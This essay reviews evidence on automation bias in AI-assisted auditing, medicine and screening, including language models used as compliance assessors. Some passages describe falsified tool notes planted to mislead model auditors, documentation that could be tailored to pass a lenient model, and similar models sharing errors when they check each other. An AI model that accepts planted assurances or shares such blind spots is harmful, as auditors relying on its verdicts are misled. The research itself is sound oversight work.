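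In newer studies, how well experts resist AI errors depends on the type of error. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, wrong marks did not sway the very experienced readers. Yet the experienced breast-screening readers in Taib's 2026 study did much worse on cancers the AI had left unmarked. Experts can examine a wrong mark and reject it, but they have no hint of where to look when a mark is missing. A firm that assigns its most senior auditors to the hardest files should not assume their seniority protects them from omission errors.

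The mammography data also show that a human can catch few of a tool's misses even without automation bias. The software found 82% of the easier cancers and 27% of the difficult ones, while the weaker readers, unaided, found 90% and 29%. If their errors were independent, the software and a reader would both miss about 8% of all the cancers. That figure rises to about 14% after allowing for the fact that both did badly on the same difficult cases. A reader who finds 75% of all cancers would then find only about 55% of those the software misses, even if the software had no influence on the reader. Auditors and compliance tools may well miss the same problems too, since both usually work from the same documents.

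### Missing prescribing alerts

The clearest comparison comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). In a simulated system, 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for nine patients each. Every patient's list included one drug that would have been dangerous to prescribe. The system sometimes gave a correct alert, sometimes gave no alerts, and sometimes missed the dangerous drug while warning against a safe one.

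| Alerts | Dangerous drugs missed |
|---|---|
| Correct | 8.3% |
| None, and the students knew it | 49.1% |
| Faulty | 77.8% |

Every student worked under all three conditions, in random order, so differences between groups cannot explain the result as they might in the mammography study. The abstract's figure of about 30% more missed errors with faulty alerts is in percentage points. The relative increase over working without alerts was 58%.

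The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always consult the drug reference, which the prescribing screen linked to. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference.

The false alarm may explain part of the effect, since a student who had just dealt with one warning could easily feel that the patient's list was now safe. False alarms also did harm of their own, as students withheld the safe drug in 64% of the cases where one appeared. A compliance dashboard with one wrong red status among many green ones could distract an auditor in a similar way.

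If the percentages in the table held for any system, alerts would still reduce missed errors as long as they caught more than about 41% of the dangerous drugs. The true threshold is probably higher, because people may check less as a system becomes more reliable. Lyell and colleagues consider checking the alerts essential but note that training, prompts and other attempts to make people do it have had little success.

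### Do current AI tools have the same effect?

The CAD product in the British trial is more than twenty years old, and current AI finds different things. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compared 210 cancers that AI had missed with 154 that human readers had missed. In hindsight, reviewers judged 17% of the AI's misses and 26% of the humans' to be very visible. Someone who reads independently can therefore catch some of the cancers that AI misses, but a reader who relaxes when the AI flags nothing can miss an obvious one.

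The harm from leaving AI-cleared cases unread depends on how many problems people would have found in them. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* looked at 85,220 mammograms that an AI would have ruled out. They included 223 cancers, and radiologists in ordinary care had recalled the patients in 141 of those cases. The AI was right about 99.7% of these mammograms, so a supervisor who checked 100 at random would have a 77% chance of finding no cancer and might conclude that nobody needs to read them. Among the mammograms the AI did not rule out were 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If radiologists found half of those with the AI's help but left the cleared images unread, they would detect 108 fewer cancers overall.

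Human second readers do not catch all of a first reader's misses either. In the double-reading study by Sossavi and colleagues, whose contributors include staff of the AI's maker, second readers overlooked 32 of the 52 cancers that AI or human first readers had missed. When the second readers knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, they corrected 19.1% of its errors, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. However, their extra scrutiny of the AI mostly removed false alarms. AI and human first readers each found about 84% of the cancers alone, but the final decisions found 91% after a human first reading and only 85% after an AI one. One reason is that second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, so distrust of the AI also contributed to the gap.

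Laboratory research is consistent with the older trials. *The message matters*, a 2024 study that reviews such experiments, reports that people miss more cancers when a tool's mark is absent or in the wrong place than when they have no tool.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and roughly the same share of the planted factual errors. These results suggest that reviewers of a fluent draft can miss omissions about as often as errors, but they do not show whether the doctors would have done better writing the messages themselves.

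An AI tool may also fail to mention a problem it can recognise. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a narrow task leave out hazards they would otherwise mention. A tool told to check how long a company keeps its logs might therefore not mention that the logs are incomplete. The paper predicts that automation bias would stop a clinician from noticing such an omission, but it did not test this on people. Nobody seems to have tested it on people who audit AI either.

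### Why a high average can hide a failure

Dashboards often combine the statuses into one percentage. If a system meets 48 of 50 mandatory requirements, the dashboard shows 96%, which looks high even though the system does not conform.

Untested requirements make the percentage even less informative. Suppose the tool tested only 40 of the 50 and the system failed two of those tests. The score then depends on how the vendor treats the other ten:

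| Treatment of the ten untested requirements | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 38 of 40, or 95% |
| Count them as met | 48 of 50, or 96% |
| Count them as unmet | 38 of 50, or 76% |

Under the first method, the company could raise its score to 97% by switching off one of the two failed tests. The conformity judgment is the same in every row because two mandatory requirements are unmet. A percentage can show a company how its preparations are going, but an auditor needs to know which requirements failed and which nobody tested.

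A dashboard with 50 passes and no failures can mislead as well. Suppose each pass is 98% reliable, meaning that the system really meets the requirement in 98 of 100 such cases. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 passes are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

The system is therefore more likely than not to fail at least one requirement. For a 95% chance that all 50 passes are right, each would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

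The auditor's own checks can improve these odds. An auditor who catches half of the wrong passes raises the chance that all the remaining passes are correct to 61%, and one who catches nine in ten raises it to 90%. With omission errors, the odds barely improve, because an auditor who trusts green statuses will catch very few wrong passes.

In practice the errors are often linked. If one answer supplies ten claims, as Kekatos and colleagues estimated, 50 passes may rest on five separate answers. The chance that all are right is then 0.98⁵, or about 90%, which is much higher than if the errors were independent. But a single wrong answer now produces ten wrong passes, so the expected number of wrong passes is one in both cases. To judge how much to trust a set of green statuses, an auditor therefore has to find out how many separate pieces of evidence it rests on.

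### The tool's reputation and the partner's wishes

An auditor may also rely on a tool because of what other people think of it. In *Is sophistication always better?*, Koreff and Perreault (2022) tested how an analytic tool's reputation affects financial auditors. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes the experiment, in which 84 auditors judged whether a client had put a reasonable value on one of its business units. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies which implied that the value was too high, so the client might be hiding a loss.

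The researchers told some auditors that the partner in charge considered earlier audits too sceptical, and others that the partner considered them not sceptical enough. They also described the analytic tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. The rest of the information stayed the same.

Auditors who believed the tool was sophisticated gave more weight to evidence in the client's favour, but only when the partner wanted less scepticism. When the partner wanted more, the description of the tool made no difference.

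A sophisticated tool seems to have made auditors feel safer reaching the conclusion the partner wanted. Koreff and Perreault also found that the combination of tool and partner changed how auditors expected their supervisor to evaluate them. Accounting Today reports that the researchers see a "halo effect", in which a good impression of one quality spreads to unrelated ones. That fits the pattern less well, because auditors who simply admired the tool should have been influenced by it under either partner.

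The experiment had four combinations, so each had only about 21 auditors if the groups were equal. It also predates current AI tools, since Koreff and Perreault had a version of the paper ready by August 2020. Still, it is easy to imagine a junior auditor on an AI audit, whose manager complains about slow, fussy audits, seeing an all-green dashboard from a well-known vendor and signing. More training on the tool would not remove the manager's pressure.

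Who built the test may also matter. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports an experiment on data analyses that auditors use to look for fraud. Of the auditors who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said more work was needed and raised the matter with their boss or the client's management. Only 26% of those who had inherited it did so. Auditors who use a compliance tool nearly always inherit its tests, and often cannot see how the vendor chose them.

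### What a summary has to show

An auditor can check a summary only if it gives enough information to reveal what is missing. At a minimum, that means:

- What the tool tested, and where. "Storage of at least 180 days, on three of four servers" exposes a gap that "Logging: compliant" conceals. The wording of the requirement should appear beside the test, so that the auditor can see how much of "adequate" the test covers.
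- What the tool did not test. Untested requirements need a status of their own, and so do tests that failed to run. Neither should count towards the score as a pass.
- How old the evidence is, next to the date of the system's last change. After the rebuilds of Paul and Nandy's advisory chatbot, for example, a result from the previous quarter would have described a different system.
- A path to the raw record. The link should open the log entries themselves, including ones the tool did not select, because another summary would have the same omissions.

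The evaluators in Park's study wanted much of the first two items. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. A list of untested requirements would do this better than an accuracy figure for the whole tool.

Auditors need quick access to the raw record. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the record is of little use if an auditor has to request access to the log store and wait three days. But easy access is not enough. Lyell's students could open the drug reference from the prescribing screen and still missed more than three-quarters of the errors when the alert was absent, so an audit firm may also have to require its auditors to open some of the green items.

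## Language models as first readers of the evidence

A dashboard status comes from a test that somebody wrote in advance. Unlike the questionnaires that Tao and colleagues surveyed, a language model can read the company's documents and logs directly. It might detect that the hiring system's logs omit the model version, even though nobody had thought to test for that.

A language-model assessor also gives the auditor reasons for its verdict. For example, it might report that the system meets the requirement because the company stores every log entry for 180 days, restricts access to the logs and reviews them monthly. An auditor could confirm all three reasons and still miss that the logs omit the model version, because none of the reasons covers it. Reasons help an auditor find false statements, but they can also keep the auditor's attention on what the assessor considered.

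Fluently written reasons may be more persuasive than a green status, but there is little evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, well-written output increases automation bias, and notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly.

### Verdicts on technical documentation

*AIReg-Bench*, which Marino, Hunter and colleagues first published in October 2025, measures how closely language models' compliance ratings match those of legal experts. The language model gpt-4.1-mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring systems. Each excerpt covered one article of the AI Act, such as that on record-keeping. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three legal experts from a team of six rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of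 compliance) to 5 (very high).

The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One excerpt about a credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. A language model's score on this benchmark therefore measures how far its ratings are from expert ratings that are themselves rather uncertain.

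Ten models rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each rating with the experts' median. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts and reached a weighted kappa of 0.863. Weighted kappa also corrects for chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median of three ratings smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than one expert's rating, so these results do not show that the model agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other.

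The models' errors often leaned one way, as these four show:

| Model | Rank correlation with the experts | Average rating compared with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.23 lower |
| GPT-4o | 0.842 | 0.46 higher |
| GPT-5 | 0.838 | 0.07 lower |
| o3 mini | 0.798 | 0.74 higher |

The most lenient model, o3 mini, rated compliance above the experts' median in 54.2% of cases and below it in only 1.7%. Five of the ten models leaned lenient, averaging between 0.24 and 0.74 points too high. The other five leaned strict but were less far off, averaging between 0.07 and 0.23 points too low.

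Despite its leniency, GPT-4o had the second-highest rank correlation of the ten models, because rank correlation depends only on whether a model puts the excerpts in the right order. An audit firm could reasonably use such a model to decide which files to read first, but if the firm let it pass every file it rated 4 or 5, too many would pass. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on the other three measures.

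People are more likely to notice an error when the verdict is too strict, because the audited company has every reason to dispute the resulting finding. A verdict that is too lenient gives nobody a reason to look again, and the company may even help to produce it. *AIReg-Bench* warns that developers could tailor their documentation to get a good rating from a language model.

Newer models have superseded all ten, and scores for their successors on this benchmark are hard to find. Results from other assessment tasks are mixed. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared five models with 26 payment-industry experts on assessments of merchants' risk. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher on average, and too high in 23 of the 25 pairings of a judging model with the model it judged. But in *EADC* (2026), a compliance benchmark, the grading model's scores on 36 responses were only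 about 0.03 points higher than a human's. An audit firm would have to measure its own assessor's scoring bias on its own kind of files, and do so again whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Questions about the AI Act

Newer models have done well on a related task. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) compared five purpose-built assistants, four from companies and one from a university, with three off-the-shelf systems on 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act. Two of the off-the-shelf systems used OpenAI's gpt-5.5. An answer counted as fully correct if it met every criterion an expert had written for the question. With a web search or a simple look-up of passages from the Act, gpt-5.5 answered about 89% of the questions fully correctly.

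Only two of the five purpose-built assistants beat all three off-the-shelf systems on the overall score, which also rewards short answers, precise references and speed. These two were fully correct about as often as gpt-5.5 with the look-up, at 89.1% and 90.3% of questions compared with 89.4%. In a harder version, where the question came at the end of a long conversation and a simulated user then challenged the first answer, gpt-5.5 with the look-up scored 89.1% and the two assistants scored 86.4% and 87.0%. A firm that buys a specialist assistant may therefore get answers that are shorter, faster or more precisely referenced but no more likely to be correct.

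Writing quality was a very poor indicator of correctness. The weakest assistant gave fully correct answers to only 62.7% of the questions, yet 97.3% of its answers passed as professional and clear. Across all the systems, 99.2% of tone judgments were passes. An auditor can therefore tell very little from a confident style about whether a paragraph on record-keeping is correct.

One of the most frequently failed questions was whether a company must keep logs if it wants to use a high-risk system for a new purpose that, according to its lawyers, falls outside the high-risk categories. The expected answer was no, but the systems failed on this point in 39 of 48 judgments. The assistant with the best overall score replied that the company must keep logs for at least six months. A model can therefore be lenient about a company's documents and still overstate what the law requires.

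Another language model, gpt-5.4, graded the answers. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judgments that Virgolin and colleagues checked, but the grader looked only for the expected points, so an answer that included them all could pass even if it also made a false claim. The challenge also tested knowledge of the law rather than the ability to apply it to evidence, which an auditor needs. A model that states the record-keeping duty correctly may still miss that a log has no column for the model version.

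Performance can also vary across parts of the Act. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reports results by chapter for four models, and all four did poorly on prohibited practices, with the best scoring below 80%.

### False assurances from another tool

A language model may receive the evidence together with the output of a tool that has already processed it, so its verdict depends partly on how it treats that output. Liu and Gao tested this on computer code in *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with one version containing a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

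An automatic analyser supplied notes about the code, and the researchers falsified some of them. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present and cited the line of code where it supposedly was. A false alarm stated that the repaired version lacked a check that it actually had. The models could refute both kinds by reading the function they were given.

False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code, and the drop was statistically significant for five of the eleven configurations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They raised it for two configurations, apparently because the model read the cited line and found the check.

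The models' written answers fit this explanation. Kimi-k3's answers disputed 61% of the false alarms but only 24% of the false assurances. Most of the other models showed a similar gap, though qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. To test whether false assurances were harder to refute, Liu and Gao asked one model to check every claim individually. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could evidently recognise most of the false assurances but had often not checked them during the audit.

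The security analysts in Bono's phishing trial showed a similar weakness when the AI wrongly labelled an email harmless. A compliance tool's green status is also an assurance, so if a tool marks the logging requirement as met and a language model reads that mark along with the files, the model may repeat it in its own verdict. The auditor would then see two matching verdicts, although the requirement was tested only once. Code functions are short and the false notes were precise, so the effect could be quite different in size for a long compliance file.

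The most successful remedy split checking and judging into two calls. In the first, the model compared each of the tool's claims with the code. In the second, it audited the function using separate lists of the confirmed and contradicted claims. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws one model caught under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain could be due to chance.

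Instructions alone were less reliable. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims it still had to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions. On a new set, the gain was about 7 points and could have been due to chance. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found a limited benefit in a different task, where two older models detected 12.1% of 145 known errors in research manuscripts under ordinary review instructions and 22.2% when told to verify the content.

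When Liu and Gao asked the model to check claims individually, it also rejected 45% of the tool's true warnings, a loss that the accuracy figures do not show. An audit firm using this method should therefore let its auditors see the rejected claims. The method also checks only the claims the tool makes, so it cannot reveal gaps the tool does not mention.

### Doctors with partly wrong advice

No auditor reviewed the models' output in these tests, so evidence of how people respond to such output has to come from elsewhere. The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

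Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and left the recommendations for the other half unchanged. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations.

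Three other doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the reasoning score on the affected cases fell by about 28 points. That would be a large effect for people who were free to ignore the advice and had recently been trained to question it.

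However, like Dratsch's mammography study, the trial had no group without the tool, so the benefit of good advice may account for part of the gap. The paper attributes the whole gap to automation bias, which this design cannot establish.

A second randomised trial, in ordinary medical care, found no sign that doctors copied a language model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot assisted before the consultation, a fairly close parallel to a first reader in an audit. A classification program could hardly distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not, and the notes showed no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

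The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is reassuring about gross copying, but if the chatbot usually wrote what a competent doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look alike whether or not anyone had copied. The comparison also cannot show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong assessment, a situation the trial in Pakistan created deliberately.

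Like the doctors in Pakistan, auditors judge a written case in limited time, and like the specialists, they are professionally responsible for a real outcome. The 14-point difference is good reason to expect that training alone will not protect auditors, but it is not an estimate of how often they would follow a wrong verdict. The closest figure from AI auditing is that Park's students submitted 94% of AI-drafted reports unchanged, but the error rate of those drafts is unknown.

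### When similar models draft and assess

Many companies now use language models to write documentation. If the auditor's tool runs on the same model or a similar one, it may assess the documentation against the same criteria the drafting model used to write it. For example, the drafting model might describe how long the hiring system keeps its logs and who can read them, but leave out the model version. If the assessing model's criteria also leave out the version, it will give the file a high rating, and the auditor will see a favourable assessment of a description that looks complete.

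The chance of such a double failure depends on each model's error rate and on how far the errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it out for two models that judge the same claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

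*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both, and the second model will catch 80% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% will get past both, and the second model will catch only about half of the first one's mistakes.

A common response is to choose the second model from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 models and found that the correlation was lower across families of models (0.26) than within them (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted differed little, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a different method of extracting the models' verdicts, this share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

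In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both models accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. An audit firm should therefore care more about how accurate the second model is than about who made it.

These measurements come from short claims with definite answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. The researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Gorbett and colleagues add that errors may coincide more often when one model assesses text that another wrote, as in the documentation example.

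*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

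GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, which would weaken the case for mixing models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheaper model from a third developer had no advantage over the original model's own review. Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten of the errors. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time.

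Models may also favour text that resembles their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), nine models judged the answers of 39 others, and each judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. Barring a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove the problem. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes research in which language models preferred job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of the applications' quality.

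*AIReg-Bench* offers a small check on this, because an OpenAI model wrote all its excerpts and four of the ten assessors were also OpenAI models. Of those four, o3 mini and GPT-4o were clearly lenient, while GPT-5 and o3 were slightly strict, so being from the same family as the model that wrote the excerpts does not alone explain the leniency in that sample.

An auditor can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which had to be true. If two models each accept both "the logs identify the model version" and "the logs do not identify the model version", they have both made a mistake. But the check misses the error when both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent. It therefore finds a smaller share of the models' shared errors as the models become more consistent.

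Neither *AIReg-Bench* nor Song's experiment measured the most worrying case, in which the drafting model leaves a gap because it does not detect that anything is missing. The breaches in *AIReg-Bench* came mostly from instructions to the drafting model, and the errors in Song's experiment were planted. To measure unintended gaps, experts would have to read model-written documentation for real systems, list what it omits, and count how many of those omissions a similar model finds.

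## When auditors distrust the tool, and when relying on it helps

An auditor can also go wrong by overruling a tool that is right. Suppose a language-model assessor reports that the hiring system's logs lack the model version, and the company responds with a well-organised log-management policy. An auditor who distrusts AI may side with the company, which would be algorithm aversion. The best evidence that auditors are prone to it comes from financial audit.

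### Discounting evidence from an AI system

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors treat the same evidence differently when it comes from an AI. The figures here are from an earlier conference version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. In the experiment, 170 senior associates from the four largest audit firms examined a fictional bank's allowance for bad loans. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, but the bank preferred to change nothing. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans. The table shows the average adjustment auditors proposed.

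| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform method using market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Staff judgment, using various methods | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank had used the uniform method, auditors who received the AI's evidence proposed correcting 40% of the disputed amount, while those who received the specialists' evidence proposed correcting 71%. When the bank had relied on staff judgment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But the bank still chose the data for the uniform method, so the method did not make its figure any more trustworthy.

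The influence of the bank's method is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered details of the case. When those people were included, the difference between the two rows was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had used AI in an audit, so some of the aversion may have come from unfamiliarity that has since worn off.

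The amount of explanation also matters. *Tell Me More?* found signs of algorithm aversion when the specialist's methods and assumptions were described in little detail. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors who have little to think through judge evidence by its source as a shortcut. If so, an auditor might dismiss a compliance tool's unexplained severity score just because software produced it.

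In this experiment the AI raised an alarm about the client, so distrusting it favoured the client. Trusting a dashboard that wrongly shows green also favours the client. An audit firm therefore can't assume that sceptical auditors will offset the effects of trusting ones, since both may report too few problems.

### Writing about one's strengths

In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue that experienced auditors discount AI partly to protect their self-regard. Audit firms now value digital skills highly, but the auditors in the study mostly ranked these skills among their weakest. Advice that relies heavily on AI may therefore remind them that their expertise is losing value.

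In the first experiment, auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills and then assessed a client's discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a present value. The client's rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist always pointed this out. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to advice from a specialist who had relied heavily on AI, and thought that specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not give the advice less weight.

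This result alone could mean that the first group became more defensive or that the second became less so. The second experiment therefore added a neutral task. Moone (2026), in the university news article *Study*, reports that auditors given this task wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Peecher and colleagues report that auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than those given the neutral task, so writing about strengths seems to have increased reliance on AI rather than merely avoiding an increase in defensiveness.

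That was an improvement here because the advice was good in every version of the case. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether the exercise helps people judge advice or just makes them more willing to accept it. A firm that used the exercise with an unreliable compliance tool might replace algorithm aversion with automation bias.

### A large trial in which relying on AI helped

The strongest evidence for relying on a tool comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening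 with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
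| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group therefore found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The small drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm.

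The AI reduced the work mainly by determining how many radiologists read each examination. It gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software did not show its marks on suspicious areas until the end of the reading.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score first, to create what they call a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists readier to clear low-risk images and more suspicious of high-risk ones. They wanted some of the anchoring that the pathology and phishing experiments measured, because it helps whenever the score is right.

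But radiologists often did not follow the score. The software flagged about the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women.

### How a good total can hide missed cancers

MASAI shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how well radiologists caught cancers the AI missed. Nobody read the AI group's images a second time without AI, and the AI never scored the control group's images, so the trial cannot show whether a low score made radiologists overlook cancers they would otherwise have found.

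In a separate study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2025), the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. A rough calculation, assuming the same rates in MASAI's control group, suggests that about 76 of every 100 cancers would have had the top score and 24 a lower one. Standard double reading would then have found about 84% of the high-scoring cancers and 40% of the others.

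Now suppose the AI group had the same mix of 76 and 24. Its overall result of 80.5% could have come about in very different ways:

| High-scoring cancers found | Lower-scoring cancers found | All cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 80% |
| 98% | 25% | about 80% |

In the second row, radiologists miss far more of the lower-scoring cancers than standard double reading would, yet the total still exceeds the control group's 73.8%. The same thing happens in the joint-detection formula when a high *s* makes up for a low *r*. The calculation is only illustrative, because the rates come from other women and the software also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 and 9.

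Smaller studies suggest that AI support can lead readers to miss cancers they would have found alone. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, when the ten experienced readers in Taib's study read alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39% when they read with the AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists judged 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%, but found 75% of the cancers, down from 81%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Their overall accuracy still rose from 74% to 80%.

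The total may matter most in a screening programme, but readers of an audit report usually take the auditor's signature to mean that a person looked for problems independently of the company's own software.

### When reviewers catch the AI's errors

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research on human oversight mixed, with some clear cases of operators noticing a system's mistakes. The more useful studies compare different kinds of mistake.

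*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which teachers in Greece reviewed a wrong mark that supposedly came from either an AI or a human colleague. According to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), more than 1,300 teachers each saw a piece of student work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a proposed mark of five out of ten. The correct mark was eight for some teachers, which made the proposal too harsh, and two for others, which made it too lenient.

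When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct one if they believed an AI had proposed it. When it was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign that the AI was rigorous. Their stated distrust of the AI, which they rated as less fair and less competent than a colleague, did not prevent this error. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers.

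This appears to contradict Commerford's experiment, where auditors gave an AI's unwelcome finding less weight than a human's. The results may differ because the bank defended its figure, while no student argued for a better mark. The human sources also differed, and an in-house valuation specialist probably carries more authority than a fellow teacher. An auditor may therefore accept a tool's harsh finding while working alone but drop it once the company objects.

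Some errors are also easier to recognise than others. In the double-reading study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny deposits and only 21% of those about harmless lumps. Large deposits are usually easy to identify as benign, whereas a lump leaves more room for doubt. Similarly, an auditor can easily refute a warning that a company keeps no logs by opening the logs, but would find it harder to refute a warning that they are inadequate.

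Reviewers are also more useful when they have information the tool lacks. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and contextual information that the AI lacked. The context improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. Likewise, an auditor who has interviewed the hiring system's engineers may know that they changed the model in May, which a tool that reads only log settings cannot detect.

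Feedback seems less dependable. DHInsights reports on experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well a treatment would work for them. Doctors saw evidence that the classification was wrong but still believed it, even when the treatment did nothing. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study. Auditors get much less feedback, so experience with a tool may teach them little about its errors.

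### The argument for rational deference

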